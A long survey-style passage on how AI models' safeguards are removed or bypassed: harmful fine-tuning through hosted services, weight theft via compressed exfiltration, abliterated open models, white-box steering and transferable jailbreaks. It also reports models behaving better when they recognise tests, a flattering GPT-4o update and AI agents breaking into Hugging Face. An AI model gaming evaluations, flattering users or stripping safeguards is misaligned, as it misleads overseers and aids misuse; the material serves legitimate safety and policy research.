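The changelog gives no reason for OpenAI's restrictions, and they may not be safety measures. According to an error message that a customer quotes in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, log-probabilities "are not supported with reasoning models". The customer still got some log-probabilities from GPT-5.1, so the limit is probably at least partly OpenAI's choice.

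Reasoning models write out their reasoning before they answer, and in a long conversation the customer's software sends earlier reasoning back to the server with each new message. If customers could write that reasoning themselves, they could presumably influence the reply much as they can with a prefilled answer. Anthropic encrypts the reasoning it sends and checks that it comes back with the same instructions, tools and messages that produced it. Its stated concern is illicit distillation, which means training another model on Claude's output. Distillation would let an outsider tamper with the other model's weights, but not with Claude's.

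### Hosted fine-tuning

Hosted fine-tuning gives customers more power over a model than any of these settings. The customer uploads examples, the provider trains the model on them, and the customer then sends prompts to the altered model without seeing its weights. An attacker can't use the service to remove a chosen direction or edit a particular matrix but, as the fine-tuning results showed, training examples alone can be enough to undo refusal.

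After the 2023 attack that compromised GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten examples, many providers began screening training data. In July 2025, Murphy and colleagues published tests of the strongest models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic then allowed customers to fine-tune. The models included GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI, Gemini 1.5 and 2.0 models through Google's Vertex AI, and Claude 3 Haiku through Amazon's Bedrock. OpenAI and Bedrock screened the training data, but Vertex AI did not.

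All the models were vulnerable. The competing-objectives form of jailbreak-tuning consistently brought StrongREJECT scores close to the maximum. Each attack used 100 harmful examples. A training job cost about $50 on average and took 1.5 to 4 hours. The researchers also tested four of the OpenAI models on MMLU, a knowledge test. Three scored about as well as before, while GPT-4.1 mini lost some accuracy.

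Researchers have evaded providers' screening of training data more than once, but screening can still limit the damage. On Vertex AI, Murphy and colleagues could also train on openly harmful data, which raised Gemini 1.5 Flash's harmfulness score about 50 percentage points above what it reached with the data used in their main comparison. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the difference was only 10 to 20 points because the main attack had already brought its score closer to the maximum.

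A provider can also test the altered model before the customer can use it, filter its answers, and shut it down. Because the provider runs the training, it could add Qi and colleagues' penalty on changes to the first few tokens. Murphy and colleagues are more pessimistic, and recommend treating the release of any fine-tunable model as if the company were also releasing an equally capable version without safeguards.

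### The end of OpenAI's fine-tuning service

OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning service in three steps, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*:

| Date | Who can no longer start a fine-tuning job |
|---|---|
| May 7, 2026 | Organisations that had never run one |
| July 2, 2026 | Organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days |
| January 6, 2027 | All remaining customers |

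OpenAI's stated reason was that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better than earlier ones, which makes much fine-tuning unnecessary. It gave this reason, rather than safety, in an email to developers quoted by the software company Tessl.

OpenAI's fine-tuning service already didn't support the company's best models. A customer noted in the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* that, by May 2026, supervised fine-tuning was available only for versions of GPT-4.1, and reinforcement learning only for o4-mini. An attacker could therefore use the service to remove the safeguards of an older model, but not those of the most capable one.

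Existing fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires the models they are based on. OpenAI plans to shut down fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini on October 23, 2026. It is due to remove GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their "mini" versions from its interface on January 14, 2027, according to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026). If OpenAI keeps to those dates, its interface will no longer offer any of the OpenAI models that Murphy and colleagues attacked.

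OpenAI's decision does not by itself end hosted fine-tuning of its models, because other platforms may support them for longer. In February 2026, Microsoft extended fine-tuning of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini for current customers of its Foundry platform (*Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, 2026). It had already promised to keep running customers' fine-tuned models after the base models retired.

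### Stolen weights

A thief who copies a closed model's weights can use every attack that works on an open-weight model. The provider can't monitor that copy, update it or switch it off.

RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* defines five security levels by the kind of attacker each would probably stop. The first level is meant to stop amateurs, the third criminal groups and insiders, and the fifth top-priority operations by the most capable states.

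A model's size gives some protection against theft, because a thief who gets into a data centre still has to get the weights out. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) examines how compression weakens that protection. Companies commonly run models at half or a quarter of their original size. Suppose a model has a trillion weights of 16 bits each, or 2 terabytes, and a thief can send out 20 gigabytes a day unnoticed. Copying the model would take 100 days at full size and 25 at a quarter of that size. A thief might compress it further than a company would, since a stolen copy does not have to run as fast.

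The paper credits Greenblatt (2024) with one proposed defence, which is to cap the data that servers can send out at the amount customers need. This works best for a model with few users. A reply of 1,000 tokens is roughly 4 kilobytes, so a service that sends 100 million such replies a day needs to send about 400 gigabytes. The thief's 20 gigabytes would be only 5% of that. The paper also considers making weights harder to compress and adding watermarks. A watermark could help trace a leaked model to its source, but it would not stop anyone from removing the model's refusals.

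Theft is also harder to prevent when more organisations run the model. Zhou and colleagues describe private deployments, common in finance, healthcare and government, in which the weights run in an environment that the customer controls or audits. Anthropic offers Claude Fable 5.2 directly and through Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which manages a version of the service, so the safety of the weights may depend partly on those companies' staff and security.

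Confidential computing can reduce this dependence by using hardware to isolate the model from whoever operates the machine. Zhou and colleagues cite work reporting that it slows most language-model requests by less than 7% on Nvidia's Hopper processors. They warn that this kind of isolation has known weaknesses, including vulnerability to side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from clues such as how long operations take.

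### Insiders with write access

An employee or intruder who can change the model that customers use can attack it without stealing a copy. The small hidden edits described earlier would reach every customer, and customers who see only the model's text output have little chance of detecting them.

A statistical test of a model's outputs can detect some changes to the model. Zhou and colleagues describe an audit of commercial services offering four open-weight Llama models, in which researchers compared each service's outputs with those of the original weights. The outputs differed in 11 of 31 cases. Compression or different software could also cause such differences, so they are not evidence of tampering, but they show how often a customer may receive something other than the published model. A closed model has no public weights to compare with, so a customer can only check whether its outputs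 have changed over time. That check would almost certainly miss a backdoor that responds to one rare phrase.

### What providers can take back

Providers can withdraw the access they sell much more easily than they can undo a theft:

| Access | What it adds to ordinary prompting | How far a provider can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
| Output probabilities | Guidance for prompt searches and, before the 2024 fixes, the weights of the final layer | Completely, though weights already recovered stay known |
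| Sampling settings | A better chance of an unusual reply on each try | Completely, but customers can still repeat requests |
| Prefilled answers | Control over the first words of the reply | Completely, but customers can still ask for a particular opening |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Lasting changes to the customer's version of the model | Completely, if every company that hosts the model agrees |
| Stolen weights | Every attack, on a private copy | Not at all |
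| Write access to the shared model | Changes that affect other users | By revoking access and restoring a clean copy, once someone notices |

Withdrawing access also limits independent safety research. Murphy and colleagues could test how well closed models resisted fine-tuning because the companies sold fine-tuning to the public. Carlini and colleagues found their attack through settings that any customer could use, although they needed OpenAI's permission to run it on the company's models. When a provider removes these features, outsiders need special access to run similar tests, and the provider decides who gets it.

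## Open-weight models and how far tampering has spread

None of those restrictions affects open-weight models, because anyone can download the weights that an attacker would have to steal from a closed developer.

### What a downloader can do

Someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without a provider's filters or monitoring. They can also edit or retrain the weights and publish the result, which other people can then alter again. Casper and colleagues point out that these chains of modification often cross national borders and make it harder to work out who is accountable for a harm.

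A developer also can't recall an open-weight model. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outside evaluators found that the new version was excessively flattering and encouraged self-harm, and the company restored the previous version. OpenAI could not have done that with its open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month, according to Casper and colleagues. It could have stopped distributing the model, making it harder to get, but existing copies would have kept working.

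Honest users also value the permanence of open weights. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published in July 2026, lists as a benefit that no provider can change or withdraw a model that someone has built on.

People who have a model's weights may still lack the hardware to run it. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, takes up about 1.56 terabytes. The nonprofit Mozilla lists 64 or more AI processors for running it, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. People working at home have to use much smaller models.

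### How many altered models there are

Most of the counts come from Hugging Face, a site where people share models. In May 2026 it listed more than 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024, according to WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR report. Stokel-Walker's *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (2026) reports more than 6,500 in July, but that count includes models with other labels, such as "uncensored", so the two numbers don't show how much the total grew between May and July. Both also depend on how uploaders label their models, and one altered model can appear several times if people upload it in different sizes or formats.

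Much of the growth probably comes from automation. The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* reported in May 2026 that Financial Times journalists had used a free tool to remove the guardrails from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware. The tool's developer told them that people had used it to make more than 3,500 models since its release the year before, and that those models had been downloaded 13 million times. Downloads are a poor guide to the number of users, because one person or automated system can download the same model many times.

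The altered models mostly comply with dangerous requests, as their makers intend. *Okay, Here is How to Build a Bomb* (Orr, 2026) reports that the security company Alice ablated models from six families and sent them 110 dangerous requests, and that the models complied with 96–100% of these. *Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026), an article in a counterterrorism journal, gives rates of 89% and 100% for two altered models already in circulation. Alice's set of requests was small, and the company has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells detection of dangerous AI activity. Shi and colleagues used more requests, and their edited 320-billion-parameter model still refused some of them.

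In September 2026, altered models became available to people with neither hardware nor skill. Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* reported that a startup in Palo Alto, California, had launched an altered version of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that Z.ai had released the month before. Customers use it through a web browser or a programming interface, so they have only black-box access to a model that someone else has already tampered with.

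This kind of service restores some of the control that open weights remove, because the company can monitor requests and turn customers away. According to SC Media, the company offered a moderation layer that let customers set their own limits and was working on preventing violent uses, but had not yet introduced robust identity checks.

### Evidence of misuse

There is little public evidence that altered text models have contributed to real harm. The NPR report calls its findings anecdotal. Several X users said they had used such models to generate pornography. Someone in a pro-Islamic State chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on a building. On a cybercrime forum, one user wanted a way around a model's guardrails to make scam calls, and another recommended an ablation tool. None of these cases establishes that an altered model helped someone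 carry out an attack or a fraud.

After a closed-door demonstration in April 2026, the US House Committee on Homeland Security said that extremists are "increasingly turning to" models without guardrails (*House Lawmakers Get a Chilling Demo of ‘Jailbroken’ AI*, 2026). The committee attributes the claim to a research centre that the Department of Homeland Security supports, but its announcement contains no figures to check the trend against.

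Hadley's organisation, Tech Against Terrorism, has recorded more than 30 plots or attacks in which AI gave operational help. They are linked to more than 70 deaths. Hadley doesn't say how many involved an altered model, and an attacker may not need one. In the organisation's tests of 27 models, only two of which were altered, compliance with harmful requests rose from 17% to 42% when the user claimed to be a researcher instead of stating a harmful purpose. NPR also notes that people have used popular chatbots with their guardrails in place to plan mass violence.

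The record of misuse is much clearer for image models. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that altered open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. This is good evidence that criminals will use altered models that suit their purposes, but it doesn't show much about how useful altered text models are for tasks such as planning an attack, where the user still has to act on the advice.

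The lack of documented cases is weak evidence of safety, because nobody can see what people ask a model on their own computer. Prosecutions also lag behind events by months or years, as Hadley points out. Some terrorism researchers are sceptical, arguing that terrorists tend to choose technology that is cheap, simple and easy to adapt, and that many predicted uses of AI remain hypothetical. Hadley replies that an altered model on private hardware fits that description. This is persuasive for small models, but the most capable ones are neither cheap nor simple to run.

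There is better evidence of what open models can do in cyberattacks than of what criminals have done with them. Stokel-Walker reports that in an Anthropic test, GLM-5.3 produced working exploits for known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. In October 2026, researchers at Epoch AI used the same model to turn Firefox security fixes into working exploits before users had received the update. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, it did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

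Tampering may add little for hacking, because open-weight models often don't refuse such requests. Safeguards barely hindered AISI's tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on hacking tasks. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused, but the testers got past this by repeating the request a few times.

### How far open models lag behind

Removing refusals doesn't make a model more capable, so the capability of the best open-weight models limits what an attacker can gain. The newest estimate comes from the engineer Sebastian Raschka, as reported in HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, a Japanese news summary from December 4, 2026. For each open model, Raschka looks for an earlier closed model that scored at least as high on a fixed index of benchmarks, then counts the days between the two releases. The lag is mostly between two and six months. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the highest-scoring open model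 in early December, matched a Claude model released 64 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind.

Other estimates from 2026 vary with the skill and the model. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports the longest, from CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre.

| Published | Comparison | Lag in months | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| December | General benchmarks, several open models | Mostly 2–6 | HeadTopics, on Raschka |
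| October | Cyber capability, GLM-5.3 | 6–7 | Epoch AI |
| September | Length of task completed | About 4.4 | Tom's Hardware, on Mozilla |
| July | Cyber capability, GLM-5.2 | 4–7 | AISI |
| May | General capability index | 4 on average | Epoch AI |
| May | Five subjects, DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 | The Decoder, on CAISI |

The shorter estimates may be too low. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post from May 2026, found that public benchmarks understated the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones, which developers can't train for as easily. The lag measured on an open model's release day also grows until another open model replaces that model.

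A lag of a few months can still mean a sizeable difference in ability. Mozilla estimated that the length of tasks closed models can handle was doubling every 5.5 months. At that rate, a model 4.4 months behind can handle tasks about 57% as long (2^(−4.4/5.5)). Mozilla put closed models at 8 to 12 hours of expert work, so the best open models would manage roughly 5 to 7 hours.

The gap is wider for anyone with ordinary equipment. On the index Mozilla used, the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the best open model of any size, and the best that fits on a single graphics processor scored 23 points below. Hosted services largely remove this disadvantage because they can run the largest models for their customers.

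AISI treats the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have similar abilities without safeguards. It estimated the lag at 6–10 months through most of 2025, but at 4–7 months in July 2026.

### The argument over open weights

Much of the research on tampering would have been impossible without open weights. Arditi and colleagues needed activations to find refusal directions, and people developing defences need weights they can train. Casper and colleagues note that the release of DeepSeek R1 let independent researchers study the safety of a nearly state-of-the-art model.

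In summer 2026, companies made a broader case for open weights in an industry letter published by Microsoft (2026). The letter compares open weights to open-source software, which gave American companies cheaper programs and a shared foundation to build on, and argues that open models spread AI more widely, increase competition and give people more control over the technology. Nvidia organised the letter, according to *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Masnick, 2026). OpenAI and Google signed it a few days late, and Anthropic did not sign. All of these companies have money at stake. Nvidia sells the processors that open models run on, while Anthropic sells only closed models.

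The developer of the ablation tool told NPR that a very small group of companies decides what a model may discuss. The developer argues that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, they will keep their power permanently.

Open weights can also help defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, of the safety group SaferAI, calls this overstated, because a hospital can't adapt as quickly as a ransomware gang, which can change its tactics in a week. The Hugging Face case supports publishing weights, but it doesn't show that defenders need models without refusals. The people NPR interviewed suggest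 that such models could be used for cybersecurity research and police simulations of terrorist attacks.

The main objection to releasing open weights is that a mistake is permanent. AISI, which uses open weights in its own research, warns that releasing a dangerously capable model creates a "persistent and irreversible" risk of misuse. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #179 Part 2* (July 2026), argues that no law can let anyone publish any open model they like and also prevent catastrophic misuse. He is right if an open model can be capable enough to cause a catastrophe, but his argument doesn't establish how capable it would have to be. The dispute is therefore mostly about the most powerful models, and about whether defenders can prepare well enough in the months before release to make publication safe.

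Hadley supports open weights but wants developers to try removing their models' guardrails before release and to publish the results. If the guardrails come off and the model is highly capable, Hadley suggests a controlled release or none. Hadley knew of no major open-weight release with a published test of this kind. This overlooks OpenAI's work on gpt-oss in 2025.

### Responses from hosts and lawmakers

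Hugging Face prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. A model that simply never refuses requests doesn't clearly break that rule. In early October 2026, the site removed an altered version of GLM-5.3 that its maker had advertised for offensive hacking. Stokel-Walker found other models on the site with similar advertising, and several more from the same uploader. Hugging Face did not explain why it had removed only that model.

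GitHub, which hosts the ablation tool, bans material that directly supports unlawful attacks but allows code that could be used to develop malware, because such code is useful for education and security research. Google told the Financial Times that ablation is a known problem for all open models and that it tests its own models before release. Removing files from the main sites would make altered models harder for casual users to find, but determined users could still make their own. The tool's developer is working on ways to keep it available if the sites act against it.

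US policy has so far focused on closed models. An executive order of June 2, 2026 required agencies to set up a voluntary review of models before release, with classified tests of the models' cyber capabilities. The Next Web reported in August that the resulting framework did not appear to cover open models.

Congress is considering stronger measures. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models. By December 4, there were three other serious proposals, described in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. One, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before release.

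Approval before release suits open weights better than a power to withdraw a model later, because published weights cannot be recalled. But a US licensing requirement would not stop a Chinese company from publishing weights in China, and many of the best open models are Chinese. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still help, but only at certain chokepoints. Hadley would place duties on the companies that store models or run them for customers, including checks on customers who use altered models at scale. Those duties could cover a hosted service like the one in Palo Alto, but not someone running a downloaded copy at home.

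## What a white-box result shows about a model reached only by prompts

Someone who can only send prompts to a closed model can't directly edit its weights or activations. For such a model, a successful white-box attack matters only if it shows something about what prompts can do.

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, argue that successfully steering a model is not evidence that a prompt could produce the same behaviour. But Che and colleagues argue that tampering with a model helps evaluators estimate how it would withstand prompt attacks they haven't seen.

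### Activations that no prompt produces

At a given layer and token position, each prompt produces one particular activation. Steering changes it by adding a vector v at every position:

r̃ᵢ = F(r̃₁, …, r̃ᵢ₋₁, sᵢ) + λv

F is the model's ordinary computation, which takes the earlier activations and the current token sᵢ. Tildes mark steered activations. Mishra and colleagues ask whether any prompt could produce exactly r̃ᵢ without steering. They show that the mapping from prompts to activations is not surjective (it does not reach every point in its target) and that the steered activations are among the points it does not reach.

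The number of possible prompts is finite, while activations can vary continuously, so the activations that prompts can produce are isolated points. Adding a steering vector might still systematically lead from one of these points to another, because researchers compute steering vectors from the model's own activations.

The main theorem assumes that the model's initial weights are drawn at random and that the steering vector v is the difference between the mean activations of two sets of prompts, with at least two prompts in each set. Under these assumptions, for any two different prompts, the probability that the steered activation of one equals the ordinary activation of the other is zero. An earlier result extends this to trained models, because a finite amount of ordinary training preserves the property.

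The proof treats the squared distance between the two activations as a function of the weights. This function is analytic, meaning that near every point it equals its Taylor series. Unless such a function is zero everywhere, a random draw of the weights has zero probability of making it zero. Mishra and colleagues therefore only need to find, for each pair of prompts, one setting of the weights at which the distance isn't zero.

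Suppose a model had a single weight w and gave prompts A, B, C and D the activations w, w², w³ and w⁴. If v were simply C's activation minus A's, adding it to A's activation would give C's activation for every w. This is why the theorem needs two prompts on each side. With C and D on one side and A and B on the other, the vector is:

v = (w³ + w⁴)/2 − (w + w²)/2

Adding this to A's activation gives C's activation only if:

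w(w − 1)²(w + 1) = 0

That happens only when w is 0, 1 or −1, and a weight drawn at random from a continuous range has zero probability of being any of these.

Someone could still choose a vector to force a match at one position, but a further theorem shows that the match almost surely does not hold at the next token.

### The same behaviour from different activations

The theorem concerns exact equality, so it would still hold if λ were one billionth. No prompt would exactly reproduce the steered activation, yet the model would almost certainly reply as if nobody had steered it. The theorem therefore can't show that prompts are unable to produce a steered behaviour. An attacker needs only a harmful answer, and many different activations lead to the same next token. Mishra and colleagues leave near matches to future work. Their proof also assumes exact numbers, whereas computers round them.

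Their experiments give some idea of how large the differences are. The researchers steered three small models (0.5 to 1 billion parameters) either away from refusal or towards an "evil" persona, using ten prompts for each. They then used a search procedure called SipIt to look for a prompt that would produce the same activations. SipIt tests every token in the vocabulary at the first position, keeps the one that gives the right activation, and moves to the next position. It recovered the original prompts from ordinary activations, but failed at the first token every time with steered ones. When the researchers accepted the nearest token at each position instead, they mostly got the original prompt back, and the model responded to it as usual.

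SipIt only considers prompts of the original length, so the researchers also tried longer ones. They put up to 64 harmful questions with compliant answers before the request. With 32 or 64 examples, Llama-3.2-1B stopped refusing many requests, but its activations were further from the steered ones than with no examples. Some of the responses counted as successes didn't provide what was requested. When asked for a hacking program, the model described a social media program to promote a secure network, which counted as a success only because it contained no refusal phrase.

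In another test, the same model was given a steered answer in its prompt and copied it word for word, but its activations differed from those produced by steering. Although copying gives an attacker nothing that wasn't already in the prompt, the test shows that identical text can come from different internal states.

The most useful experiment compares how often each kind of attack succeeds. Mishra and colleagues sent 572 harmful requests to seven models and either made the reply begin with "Here" or steered the model away from refusal. The table gives results for four of the models.

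| Model | No attack (%) | Supplied first word (%) | Steering (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 48 | 77 | 100 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16 | 96 | 98 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4 | 93 | 99 |
| Llama 3 8B with latent adversarial training | 0 | 0 | 91 |

The bottom row supports their conclusion better than the theorem does. Steering almost always stopped this model from refusing, while the supplied word had no effect. But this result comes from one model and one simple attack, and another prompt might have worked. In the other six models, both attacks succeeded at least 77% of the time, so a model that was vulnerable to steering was usually vulnerable to the supplied word too. The researchers counted any reply without a refusal phrase as a success, which probably inflates all these rates.

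### Predicting prompt attacks from tampering

Che and colleagues studied the same question across many versions of one model. For each of their eight unlearning methods, they saved eight versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct during training. They also included a version released by the developers of TAR, for a total of 65 models. They applied all 11 prompt and tampering attacks to every model and measured how much each attack raised the model's WMDP-Bio score.

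Some versions had forgotten little, and others could barely write, so the analysis gave more weight to models with a high unlearning score:

score = [(biology before − biology after) − (utility before − utility after)] / (biology before − 0.25)

The overall score is the drop in the biology score minus the drop in utility, divided by 0.45, the drop that would take biology from 0.70 to the 0.25 expected from guessing. Utility combines two exam-style tests with a test of conversation. In the best version from circuit breaking, biology fell from 0.70 to 0.26 and utility fell by only 0.01, for an overall score of 0.43 / 0.45, or 0.96. In the best TAR version, biology fell by 0.42 but utility fell by 0.38, for an overall score of 0.09.

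Each model then had 11 numbers, one for each attack. If the attacks had nothing in common, describing the models would take about 11 independent quantities. In a principal component analysis, which identifies combinations of numbers that vary together, three combinations captured 89% of the variation. Che and colleagues take this as a sign that different attacks exploit related mechanisms. Part of this pattern may have a simpler cause, which is that none of the 11 attacks can restore much knowledge to a version saved early in training, because little is missing.

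Models that gained more from perturbed activations, pruning or benign fine-tuning also tended to gain more from prompt attacks. Fine-tuning on biology papers predicted those gains less consistently, but it gave a better upper limit on them because it was usually stronger than any prompt. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of LoRA and full fine-tuning at least matched the best prompt attack.

Team members from the UK AI Security Institute tested this with a private attack that most of the team had never seen. Fine-tuning did at least as well as the private attack on 60 of the 65 models. The correlations were weaker than before, although pruning and benign fine-tuning still correlated with the private attack's success.

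Tampering results also gave a modest but useful improvement in predicting the result of the worst prompt attack on each model. With four predictors, the correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.77 using prompt attacks alone and 0.83 when the predictors could include tampering, which raised the share of variation explained from about 59% to 69%.

A white-box result can set a very loose upper limit on what prompts can recover. Fine-tuning for at most 50 steps recovered more than 30 percentage points from every unlearning method that left the model generally usable, while prompts recovered little of what unlearning had hidden. The score after tampering is the relevant figure for an open-weight model, but for a closed model it includes a safety margin, because the risk from prompts could be far lower.

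The main limitation is that all the models come from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The 65 versions are also far from independent, since 64 come from only eight training runs. The predictions worked less well across tasks. The rise in a model's WMDP-Bio score after an attack was a poor predictor of its result on the institute's own biology test. The two were weakly related only for pruning and benign fine-tuning.

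Che and colleagues repeated the work on refusal with nine versions of the same Llama model. Fine-tuning was again usually stronger than prompts, but they found no clear evidence of a reliable correlation between the two kinds of attack. Nine models are too few to settle whether one exists. Tampering results did correlate well with results from a private multi-turn attack developed by the company Haize Labs.

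This is consistent with the theorem, because two attacks can succeed on the same models for a shared reason, such as knowledge that training suppressed but did not remove, even if they put a model into different internal states. The pattern can still fail for an individual model, as it does for the Llama model with latent adversarial training.

A failed white-box attack may be more informative than a successful one. Every prompt is also a sequence of embeddings, so if no sequence of embeddings could break a model, no prompt could either. But a sequence that does break the model may not correspond to any prompt, because most embeddings match no token. An evaluator also can't try every sequence, and an attack may fail because its search was poor.

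### Prompts that carry over from open models

White-box access to an open-weight model can also help an attacker find prompts that work on a closed one. The theorem does not apply here, because the closed model processes these prompts as it would any others. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) note in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were found using open models.

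In *Refusal Before Decoding*, Collu, Conte and colleagues (2026) tested whether reading activations improves the search for prompts that a model won't refuse. They ranked candidate prompts with a probe that predicts refusal partway through the model. On a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters, each round of the search was up to 72% faster than with an existing method that runs the whole model, but the search succeeded on 82% of requests, compared with 89% for the existing method. On a small Llama model, the resulting prompts worked on 74% of requests, compared with 66% for the existing method's prompts. On a small Qwen model, the rates were 50% and 27%.

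The probe mattered less on the two small models. When Collu and colleagues reversed its score, so that the search favoured prompts the probe predicted the model would refuse, the attack worked about as well. So most of the success on these models apparently came from rewording alone. They tested transfer only among these three open models.

Other recent studies have tested attacks on closed models. In *JailBound*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched for effective embeddings in Qwen2.5-14B and converted them into text, which lowered the average success rate by about 7 percentage points. *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes prompts developed on Qwen3-8B. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes an attack image made with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

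| Source | Closed target | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16–26 |
| Wu and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | 23–36 |
| Wu and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29–44 |
| *Attention-Guided Reward* | o4-mini | 64 |
| *Attention-Guided Reward* | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71 |
| *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks* | GPT-5 | 26 (24 without the attack) |
| *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks* | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 (30 without the attack) |

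These rates are not directly comparable because the studies used different requests. The 64% and 71% are for prompts that had already worked on the open model, which favours the attack. In the same test, Greedy Coordinate Gradient reached only 2–3%, so a low success rate for an older attack is little evidence that newer ones will fail.

Wu and colleagues started their search from prompts that were already jailbreaks, so some of their success on closed models may come from those prompts rather than from the search. On open models with 6 to 9 billion parameters, the starting prompts worked 16–40% of the time. Six of those models were also transfer targets, and on these the prompts optimised on Qwen2.5-14B had success rates roughly 12 to 36 percentage points higher than the starting prompts.

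An attack's success on the open model was also a poor guide to how well it transferred. Wu and colleagues ran two versions of their search, and the version that usually did worse on the model it attacked directly transferred better to every target.

The image attack barely transferred. Its developers blame the size gap between their small model and the commercial ones. Size can't be the only factor, since text prompts from a model of about the same size did much better on other closed models. All the closed targets in the table date from 2025, so the rates may not hold for the newest models.

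### The case for white-box audits

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that auditors need white-box access even when users will reach the model only through prompts. An auditor limited to prompts can find failures but can't try enough inputs to show there are none, and can't test the model separately from the filters around it. A developer who knows the test questions might train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying problem.

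With access to a model's internals, an auditor can run stronger attacks, fine-tune the model to look for hidden abilities, and examine what its activations represent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter users according to their politics. Suppose a classifier can't tell from the activations whether a user has said they are liberal or conservative. They consider that failure stronger evidence against political flattery than any number of sample conversations. This is true if the classifier is good enough to find the information wherever it is in the activations. Success would show only that the model has the information, not that it uses it.

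Auditors with access to a model's weights might leak them. To reduce this risk, Casper and colleagues suggest an interface that keeps the weights on the developer's servers. Someone would have to check the requests, because some outputs could let an auditor reconstruct the weights. Auditors could also work at the developer's offices, and Casper and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear sites.

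*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum auditors need, but leaves open when they need more. Black-box tests carry less risk than deeper access, work on any kind of model, and measure how the system would behave in practice. Mishra and colleagues' results strengthen the case for this minimum, since an auditor who reported only steering attacks could exaggerate the danger to a closed model's users. White-box tests matter more if the provider sells fine-tuning or someone might steal the weights, and auditors can also use them to estimate what future prompts might achieve. An audit report should therefore give prompt and tampering results separately, as Mishra and colleagues recommend.

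### Steering a model that recognises tests

Developers also use white-box access to check whether their own prompt-based tests are misleading. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, a problem known as evaluation awareness. The developer can compute a steering vector for this recognition, steer against it and run the test again.

Anthropic has steered several Claude models against evaluation awareness. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* covers the effects on scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave and on longer automated audits. According to a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, this steering made Claude Opus 4.6 modestly more likely to cooperate with misuse and with harmful operator instructions, and had limited effects on other tests.

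Anthropic offers two explanations. Opus 4.6 may be more willing to help with misuse in real conversations than the tests suggest. Alternatively, checking whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case the protection would also work in real conversations. Mowshowitz says it shouldn't be difficult to find out which is right. One way would be to see whether the same internal signal is active during real attempts at misuse.

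Steering itself could also cause the observed effect. In earlier experiments, even random vectors weakened refusal, and a steered model is in a state that no real conversation would produce exactly. Steering experiments therefore need random vectors of equal strength as a control.

*Evaluation Awareness*, a summary by hugobowne, reports similar results for Claude Mythos Preview. Steering increased cooperation with misuse but had little effect on deception, power-seeking or self-preservation. The steered model still misbehaved less often than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without steering, though this comparison doesn't show how often any of them would misbehave in ordinary use.

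### What outside testers get

Developers have every kind of access to their own models. In its assessment of Opus 4.6, Anthropic also used attribution graphs, which trace how internal features lead to an output, and activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

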